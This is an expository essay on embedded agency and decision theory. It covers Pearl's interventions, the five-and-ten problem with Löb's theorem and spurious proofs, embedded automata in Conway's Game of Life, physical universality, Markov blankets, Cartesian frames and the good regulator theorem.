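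Pearl's theory contains a test for this choice. Each equation must describe an independent mechanism, one that could be changed without changing the others. Unplugging the heater leaves the walls as they were, so the room still loses one degree per step. Cutting the power to the whole building might also stop the ventilation and slow the cooling, in which case replacing only the heater's rule would be wrong. The change doesn't have to be one that people can carry out. Pearl gives the example of using the theory of gravity to predict what would happen to the tides if a meteor hit the moon.

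Some variables fail the test because there are many ways to set them. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined. People can reach the same weight through diet or through exercise, and the two may affect the risk of death differently, so "set the weight to 80 kilograms" doesn't describe a single intervention. A modeller who wants to keep the variable has to add diet and exercise to the model and intervene on those.

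Whether mechanisms are separate can also depend on the length of a time step. Weinstein constructs a four-bit system that splits into two coupled parts when it is advanced one step at a time, but not when it is advanced two steps at a time. Over two steps, information from a bit private to one part has time to reach the other part and combine with the information there.

These tests justify replacing a rule without assuming that anyone is outside the world. The person who pulls the plug is part of the universe, like the heater, but is missing from the model. This justification is less satisfying when the model includes the person and the person is using the model to decide whether to pull the plug.

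### An environment that contains the agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of images, so he can work out the result of each sequence of presses and choose the best. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She has only an environment, with no function from actions to results, and her choice is one of the facts about that environment.

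In programming terms, Alexei's environment is a function f(a), which runs for any action a. Emmy's is a program U that takes no input and runs Emmy's own program A inside it. The difference matters even if U is trivial. Suppose A returns 5 or 10, depending on which of two banknotes the agent takes, and U runs A and returns the same number as the payoff. Anyone reading U can see that 10 is better by replacing the call to A with 5, then with 10, and comparing the results. This is Pearl's surgery applied to a line of code.

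Demski and Garrabrant object that this reader has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent was, and they consider that division most of the work. The hole is easy to find here because U mentions A only once. Suppose instead that U runs A twice, as the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. If only one call is replaced, defecting gets that player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but if both are replaced, cooperating gets each player 3 and defecting only 1. The rules of surgery don't determine how many of the calls in this same program count as "the agent's action".

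An agent can compare actions without surgery by conditioning on each action in turn. But an agent that knows its own program may know which action it will take. Any other action then has probability 0, so its conditional expected payoff is 0/0, which is undefined.

### The five-and-ten problem

Logic seems to avoid the division by zero, because "if A returns 10, then U returns 10" is meaningful whether or not A returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that relies on such statements. It knows its own program and that of U, and it works as follows:

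1. It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

One would expect it to return 10, because taking the five isn't better. Given enough time to search, it returns 5.

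The reason is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". Suppose P is provable, and that the agent has time to find the proof. Then:

- The agent finds that 5 beats 0, so it returns 5.
- U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
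- A does not return 10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.

So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the two programs, and it also works within the agent's formal system. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable in that system. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof is valid and P is true. The mistake is to treat the second half of P as information about what would happen if the agent took the ten. Statements of the same kind are true of the closed room. After the first step the heater is never off at 19 degrees, so it is true that whenever the heater is off at 19 degrees, the next temperature is 25. But setting the heater to off at 19 degrees would make the next temperature 18. Demski and Garrabrant call proofs like that of P spurious. The agent cannot correct the error by thinking longer,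 or by trying the ten, because the proof stops it from trying.

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but an agent's search for a proof has to end. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources. The same kind of self-reference can also help agents, since Critch shows that those able to write proofs about one another can reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

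*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent does what its earlier self would have committed it to do. In the post's example, the agent checks a proof it receives from elsewhere and, if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, takes that action. A malicious searcher can then steer the agent with valid proofs. Readers pointed out in the discussion of the post that the searcher only has to ignore the natural proofs and wait for a spurious one.

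### Searching in a fixed order, and playing chicken

One repair is to let the agent act on the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions, starting with the shortest proofs. In the problem above it takes the ten, because a few lines are enough to prove that each action yields its own number. But this relies on the world being simple. Demski and Garrabrant point out that U can be replaced with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing. This makes the correct proof longer but not the spurious one, which never has to work out what U does when the agent takes the ten. If U is complicated enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

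A stronger repair uses a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops exactly when the proof exists, so the oracle also reports what is provable. The agent proceeds in two stages:

1. For each action, it asks whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If there is, it takes the action at once.
2. If there is no such proof for any action, it looks up the provable payoff of each action and takes the best.

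The first stage is known as playing chicken with the universe. Suppose there were a spurious proof that U returns 0 if A returns 10. U's code gives a proof that U returns 10 in that case, so the two proofs together imply that A does not return 10. The agent would have found a proof of this in the first stage and returned 10, so the formal system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent returns 10.

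No program can be a halting oracle, but in simple cases the agent can do without one. It has to search further in the first stage than in the second. Any proof of a spurious payoff would then imply a slightly longer proof that the first stage would already have found. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's report *UDT with known search order* (MIRI, 2014) studies agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order, and concludes that they can guarantee the best result only by playing chicken. For agents with an oracle, another use of Löb's theorem shows why. If an agent would not take some action on learning that it provably won't take it, then it provably won't take it, whatever the universe is like, and in some universes that action is the best one.

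The guarantee covers universes whose payoff provably depends on the agent's action alone, and it requires the axioms to be true. An agent with one false axiom might step off a cliff after proving that it never will.

### Copies and experiments

In another proposal, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent performs the surgery itself. It numbers its decisions and, for each possible action, considers a copy of itself that takes that action as soon as it reaches the current decision. It looks for a proof that one of these copies does best, and takes that copy's action. The copy that returns 10 gets 10, so the problem disappears. But when the prisoner's dilemma contains two calls to A, someone still has to specify whether the copy replaces one player or both.

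A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* raises a similar objection to a proposal that hides the agent's source code from the part that searches for proofs. Hiding the code blocks the argument from Löb's theorem, because the searcher can no longer deduce what the agent does with a proof, but it also restores the separation between agent and world that Emmy was supposed to lack. The reflective-oracle agents avoid the five-and-ten problem too, with the same separation, since the environments they ask about take an action as input.

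Real agents may never be fully certain of their own behaviour. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the answers can still be bad. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case where it does. An agent that nearly always turns left may think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect disaster if it turns right. In a case like this, according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that conditions on taking the best action would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

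The agent can instead collect evidence by sometimes choosing an action at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. If it takes the ten in one round out of a hundred, it eventually learns that the ten is worth 10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this evidence matters for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders. A trader can bet that the payoff will be terrible if the agent takes the ten. If the agent believes this and takes the five, the bet is never settled, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it in the next round. Exploration settles some of these bets by making the agent sometimes take the ten.

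Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the rest. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to playing chicken. Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft chosen rarely and at random might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. If the applicant concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would see the policy and not hire them.

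People take the ten without any of these devices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a person who knows they will take the ten might think something absurd about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind", but would still expect it to be worse. They use the example because it shows that nobody has a general account of what an agent computes when it considers an action it won't take, not because they expect future machines to get stuck on this choice. In 2019 they listed the lack of such an account among the open problems of decision theory. The restricted model in the 2026 work of Baltieri and colleagues has the same gap, since it makes no prediction for an action that the agent never takes.

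## An agent as a region of a closed world

Emmy, the agent who lives in the world she acts on, still seems to have an inside and an outside. If a closed model consists of many small parts, a modeller can treat some of them as the agent and the rest as its environment, and look for actions and observations in the model's own rule without changing the model.

Conway's Game of Life is a convenient closed world for this. It runs on an infinite grid of cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and a dead cell with exactly three becomes live. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

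Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, use Life as their example of a universal-local environment. An environment is universal if it can simulate any Turing machine from a suitable starting state. It is local if each cell's next value depends only on a finite set of nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere. The paper is about continual learning, in which an AI system never stops adapting, and starts from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is bigger than the agent. Earlier work limited the agent by capping its memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues want the limit to follow from the agent's place inside the world.

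### The ring around a region

Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the contents of a 10 by 10 region one step later depend only on its present contents and on the ring of 44 cells around it. For two steps ahead, the ring is two cells thick and has 96 cells. For ten steps ahead, it is ten cells thick and has 800.

Lewandowski and colleagues define an embedded automaton as a finite set of internal cells together with input cells and output cells. The input and the current internal state determine both the next internal state and the output. Their proposition is that if the input cells are exactly the cells that can influence the internal cells within some number of steps, then the rest of the world is a partially observed Markov decision process for the automaton, and the automaton is a policy with a memory. The input cells contain the observation and the output cells contain the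 action. Observation is partial because the automaton receives information about the rest of the world only through the input cells.

The condition excludes influences that bypass the input. Suppose a designer builds a large machine in Life and puts its input cells on one side only. A stray pattern that hits the other side changes the machine's state without passing through the input cells, so the input no longer accounts for what the machine does next. A wall around the machine would not satisfy the condition either, because the condition concerns which cells the rule refers to, regardless of what they contain.

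But if the modeller takes the whole ring as the input, every finite region meets the condition, including a patch of dead cells. The proposition therefore shows that any such region has an interface, but does not distinguish agents from other regions.

The proof also has two gaps. It treats the state of the whole world as the environment's state. That state includes the agent, so it already determines the action. The proof also assumes that the input and internal cells determine the next contents of the output cells. For a square region, this holds only if the output cells belong to the region, because the next contents of any cell outside the region depend partly on cells beyond the ring.

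Both gaps close if the environment is only the cells outside the region and the action is the contents of the region's outermost layer, which holds the only cells in the region that affect the outside within one step. The 10 by 10 region then has 36 output cells and 2^36 possible actions. The region is a Moore machine, the outside is a Mealy machine that outputs the contents of the ring, and coupling the two reproduces Life.

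Life's rule determines the next state of the outside for each of the region's 2^36 possible actions, including those the region never takes. Because the rule is local and every cell has its own copy, the agent and environment have the separation that the closed map of the room lacked.

### What fits inside a region

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of possible internal states limits an embedded automaton's capacity. A region of n cells has 2^n possible contents, so a 4 by 4 region has 65,536. If the ring of cells around the region never changes, the region's contents must start to repeat within that many steps. Even with changing inputs, the region is a finite machine and cannot count without limit, although the world around it has no such limit. AIXI, which no program can compute, does not fit into any region of such a world.

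This bound applies to the region alone. A Turing machine also has finitely many control states, but its tape gives it more memory. A region that leaves patterns outside itself and reads them back later gains memory in the same way, like a person with a notebook.

Being inside the world limits an automaton in two further ways. It needs a minimum number of cells, including its input and output cells, so it cannot sense or change arbitrarily small details. It may also need many steps of Life to carry out one step of its own, while its surroundings keep changing.

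Lewandowski and colleagues propose that an agent with limited capacity should keep its behaviour complex but predictable from its past. They measure this by interactivity, the number of bits by which knowing the agent's past shortens the shortest program that outputs its future behaviour. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that always does the same thing, because that program is short even without the past, and for an agent that copies coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict its future. The highest possible interactivity grows with capacity, but they describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative.

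Their experiment uses prediction errors to approximate the score, and it has no environment. A neural network receives only its own previous action as input, so the network and its learning rule form a closed system. Linear networks with several layers sustained their score, but the score collapsed in networks with a standard nonlinear step between layers.

### Following a glider

A glider is a pattern of five live cells that fits in a 3 by 3 square. It reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After twelve steps it has left its original square completely.

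A glider soon leaves a fixed region drawn around it, and only dead cells remain. The proposition about embedded automata still applies to that region. A modeller could instead follow the glider by moving the region one cell along the diagonal every four steps. The region's next contents would still depend on a finite area, the 11 by 11 square centred on its new position. But if the glider hits something and turns, the region keeps moving along the old diagonal without it.

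Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that an agent cannot be defined as a set of cells. He requires a definition to allow for things that gliders and living organisms do. Gliders consist of several cells and exchange those cells as they move. They also vary from one history of the grid to another. In one of his examples, two gliders in separate histories cover the same cells and differ only in that the values of the centre cell and the one below it are swapped. One glider travels down and to the right, and the other travels up and to the right. The set of cells they cover therefore does not distinguish the two gliders.

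Biehl therefore represents an agent as a spatiotemporal pattern, a list of particular cells at particular times together with their values. Most such patterns, such as half a glider together with a distant live cell, are not things in any ordinary sense. His criterion for a thing, or "entity", is that every part makes every other part more probable. For every way of dividing a pattern x into parts x₁, …, x_m, it requires

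p(x) > p(x₁) p(x₂) ⋯ p(x_m).

A simple example has two cells, A and B, that never change. Each is live with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The pattern "A is live at times 0, 1 and 2" has probability 1/2. Splitting it into three single moments gives parts whose probabilities multiply to 1/8, and splitting it into one moment and the other two gives 1/4. Both products are smaller than 1/2, so the pattern is an entity. The pattern "A and B are live at time 0" is not an entity, because its probability is 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2.

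Checking the criterion takes a lot of computation. A pattern of just ten values can be divided into parts in 115,974 ways, and Biehl accepts that large systems would require substantial approximations. The result also depends on probabilities, which in a deterministic automaton such as Life can come only from those the modeller chooses for the starting states.

### Actions without free inputs

Biehl's definition of an action compares two possible histories. An entity performs an action at time t if another entity exists in a second history such that:

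- at time t, the two entities cover the same cells
- at time t, all the other cells have the same values in both histories
- at time t + 1, the entities differ

If gliders count as entities and the rest of the grid is the same in both histories, the two gliders meet this definition. Each acts by moving in its own direction, which an observer elsewhere on the grid could not have known in advance. Biehl mentions that people once took lightning for the act of a god, and stopped when they understood how it works. He expects that anyone able to follow a whole brain in detail would see no more action in it than in a falling apple.

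This definition depends heavily on hidden states. After the first step, no two possible histories have the same temperature but different heater settings, so the heater never acts. A heater with a hidden timer could act, because the same temperature might occur at different timer positions.

An action in this sense need not affect anything outside the entity. A change to a bit inside it counts as an action even if the bit never influences another cell. Biehl calls the definition deliberately weak and treats the pursuit of goals separately.

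Biehl defines perception by grouping the possible surroundings according to their effect on the agent's next step. A single cell in Life has 256 possible patterns of neighbours, but they fall into three groups. Exactly three live neighbours make the cell live, exactly two leave it as it is, and any other number makes it dead. A region may therefore perceive much less than the ring of cells around it contains. For entities in general, Biehl's definition of perception is unique only if the entities cannot overlap, which his criterion does not guarantee.

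### Controlling the surroundings

An embedded agent may influence the cells next to it, but influence is much weaker than control. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) asks whether a world's rule can allow one part to control another completely.

Janzing starts with an experiment in which a computer fires laser pulses at trapped ions to change their state. Once the program is running, nobody needs to intervene, so the computer, laser and ions together behave as one closed system. The program and the presence of the laser are part of that system's starting state. If the same laws govern the whole system, a physicist should be able to place the boundary between controller and controlled anywhere. Otherwise each controller needs another controller to set it up, without end.

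He calls a cellular automaton physically universal if, for every finite region and every transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside carries out that transformation after some number of steps. The same arrangement must work for all possible contents of the region. A region of three two-valued cells has 8 possible contents and therefore 8^8 = 16,777,216 transformations, each of which needs an arrangement.

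Putting chosen contents into a region is much easier. Suppose the rule moves every value one cell to the right at each step. To get 101 into three cells, one writes 101 in the three cells to their left and waits three steps. But no arrangement could make this rule replace each 0 in the region with a 1 and each 1 with a 0, because the rule only carries the old values away.

Janzing left open whether physically universal automata exist. Luke Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional one in 2014, and Salo and Törmä constructed a one-dimensional one in 2015 (*A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*). In such a world, one can build a machine that takes apart any pattern in a region and replaces it with a transformed version.

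Life can simulate any Turing machine, but it is not physically universal. One example uses two 5 by 5 regions, one with all its cells dead and the other with only its centre cell live. The live cell dies because it has no live neighbours, and the cells around it stay dead because each has only one. After one step the two cases are identical, whatever lies outside the region. So no single arrangement of the outside can turn the empty region into the one with a live centre and also do the reverse.

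In a physically universal automaton, no finite wall can protect a region forever. Janzing proves this by contradiction, supposing that a finite wall keeps a region in state c from, say, step 100 onwards, whatever happens elsewhere. By physical universality, some arrangement of the remaining cells swaps the region and its wall with an area of the same shape more than 100 cells away. The swap takes more than 100 steps, because information travels at most one cell per step. The region must then contain whatever was in the distant area, which need not be state c, and this contradicts the supposition.

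A region that is easy to control is also hard to isolate. Suppose ten two-valued cells are enough to trigger a swap between a region of 100 cells and another of the same size. If the surroundings are random, those ten cells have the right values by chance once in 1,024 cases. By Janzing's bound, by the time the swap would be complete, the region has at least 100/1,024 (about 0.1) bits of entropy, even if it started with none.

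Physical universality makes an agent vulnerable as well as powerful, because the agent is also a finite region and some arrangement of its surroundings would rewrite it completely. The definition requires only that a suitable arrangement exist as a starting state, not that an agent could build it. It also covers only a single transformation, whereas agents act repeatedly. *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) therefore considers sequences of transformations that must all follow from one initial set-up, with no new preparation in between.

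### Markov blankets

Any finite region of Life can have an interface, so a theory of agents needs another reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another. One view is that the boundary is a fact about the dynamics, which an observer can discover. The neuroscientist Karl Friston takes a similar view, using Markov blankets to define living organisms.

A set of variables is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside if, once its values are known, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. In symbols,

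p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) p(outside | blanket).

The ring around a region of Life is not always a Markov blanket, even though every influence on the region has to cross it. The equation concerns probabilities at one moment, and earlier events may have correlated the region with the outside. Suppose a device sends the same random bit in two directions, and one signal enters the region while the other travels away. When both signals have left the ring, the ring is empty, but the contents of the region still reveal the bit outside, so the ring is not a Markov blanket at that moment.

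The equation can also hold when one variable directly influences another. Suppose that at each step bit A copies bit B, and a new coin toss then sets B. At any one moment A and B are independent, so the equation holds with no blanket variables. Yet B determines A's next value. Someone who looked for boundaries in the statistics of single moments would wrongly conclude that B does not influence A.

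Biehl criticises Friston's 2013 formulation for another reason. The formulation identifies structures at one moment and then again at the next, without a rule for matching them up. The match is obvious for a lone glider, but when two gliders collide and one emerges, nothing in the blankets determines whether it is the first, the second or a new one.

The blanket could consist of different variables at each step, as it would have to for anything that moves, but this would still require the matching rule. Biehl's patterns avoid the problem because they already extend over time. They still depend on the probabilities of the starting states, as do Markov blankets in a deterministic world. The boundary therefore depends on those probabilities as well as on the dynamics.

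### Cartesian frames

On the other view, the modeller supplies the boundary. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which Rohin Shah summarises in his Alignment Newsletter, make this explicit. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, a set of possible worlds, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. Because a frame takes choice as given, one cannot apply it directly to deterministic physical laws, as Shah points out.

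Suppose the environment's options are starting room temperatures of 19 and 20 degrees, and the agent sets the heater for one step. A world is a pair consisting of the starting temperature and the next one.

| Agent's option | Environment starts at 19 | Environment starts at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19, then 20 | 20, then 21 |
| Off | 19, then 18 | 20, then 19 |
| On at 19, off at 20 | 19, then 20 | 20, then 19 |
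| Off at 19, on at 20 | 19, then 18 | 20, then 21 |

An agent controls a property of the world if one of its options makes the property true whatever the environment does, and another makes it false. Here the agent controls whether the room gets warmer.

An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has an option equivalent to "a if the property holds, b if not". The agent observes the starting temperature when it has all four options, but would not with only "on" and "off", since neither of those depends on the temperature.

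It follows that an agent cannot observe anything its own choice affects. Suppose that, for some option of the environment, the agent's option a makes a property true and its option b makes it false. The option "b if the property holds, a if not" would make the property false if it were true and true if it were false. The same contradiction arises when two Mealy machines form a loop without a delay.

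Frames let a modeller compare different boundaries in one situation. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the possible worlds differ only in whether anyone pressed it. Together they can ensure that it is pressed or that it isn't. Alice alone can ensure that it is pressed, but not that it isn't, because Bob is part of her environment. Her frame and Bob's do not determine the team's frame, since both would look the same if a third person could also press the button. If the worlds also differ in who pressed it, the two frames do determine the team's frame.

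A frame has no built-in notion of time, but it can represent events over time if its options are policies and its worlds are whole histories. To model a chess player after her third move, the modeller treats her first three moves as part of the environment. As the game goes on, she controls less and observes more.

A region of Life also gives a frame. The agent's options are the possible starting contents of the region, the environment's options are the possible starting contents of the rest of the grid, and Life's rule determines the history that follows from each pair. Life runs from one starting state, and it is the modeller, not the rule, who introduces other starting states and chooses where to divide them between agent and environment.

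### Beliefs that an observer attributes

The dynamics can limit what a modeller may say about an agent, even if the modeller draws the boundary. The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. They prove instead that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

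The observer chooses a good set, the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in the regulating set.

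Suppose the heater succeeds when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. The pairs (on, 19) and (off, 20) lead to each other, so they form a regulating set. The observer can interpret the heater as believing that the room is at 19 degrees when the heater is on and at 20 when it is off. The belief updates correctly because the heater switches off when the room reaches 20 and on when the room falls to 19.

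If any temperature from 17 to 22 degrees counts as success, the largest regulating set gives the heater vaguer beliefs, 17 to 21 when it is on and 18 to 22 when it is off. A perfect reasoner would learn the exact temperature from a reading of 20, but the heater's new state represents only the belief that it is between 18 and 22. Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting, as long as the agent's new beliefs include every state consistent with its old beliefs and the evidence. The smaller regulating set also lies within this wider good set, so the observer could equally take the heater to be certain.

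According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if the observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply success. The main step of the proof is that the coupled system stays in a set of pairs of agent and environment states exactly when the corresponding beliefs update consistently. Both conditions require that, from any pair in the set, the environment's next state is among those paired with the agent's next state.

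No observer can interpret the heater as successfully keeping the room between 22 and 24 degrees, because every starting state leads to the cycle between 19 and 20. But the definitions also allow beliefs about an environment other than the real one. If the observer takes the heater to believe that its thermometer reads three degrees low, the heater could be aiming for 22 and 23 degrees and believe that it is succeeding. The dynamics therefore limit which combinations of goals and beliefs are possible, but do not determine the goal on its own.

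In a project description published by the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund work on the theorem, researchers write that observers have some, but not complete, choice about whether to view a system as an agent. The theorem leaves a great deal of choice, because every machine regulates the good set that contains all states and so has at least one interpretation.

Some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop has one state and no sensors, yet it succeeds in holding a door open, so under the theorem it can be interpreted as having a single belief about the door, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that their theorem gives engineers no reason to build every regulator around a model.

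An observer has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this freedom. Researchers could study every possible division of a system into agent and environment, or find a numerical measure for ranking the choices. They could also use a biological criterion and count every state in which the agent still exists as good.

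A block in Life, which is a square of four live cells, illustrates the biological option. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing reaches it. The largest regulating set pairs the block with every arrangement of the outside that never disturbs it. The theorem attributes to the block the belief that it is safe, even when a glider is about to hit it. This is because the four cells cannot register the threat without changing, and any change destroys the block.
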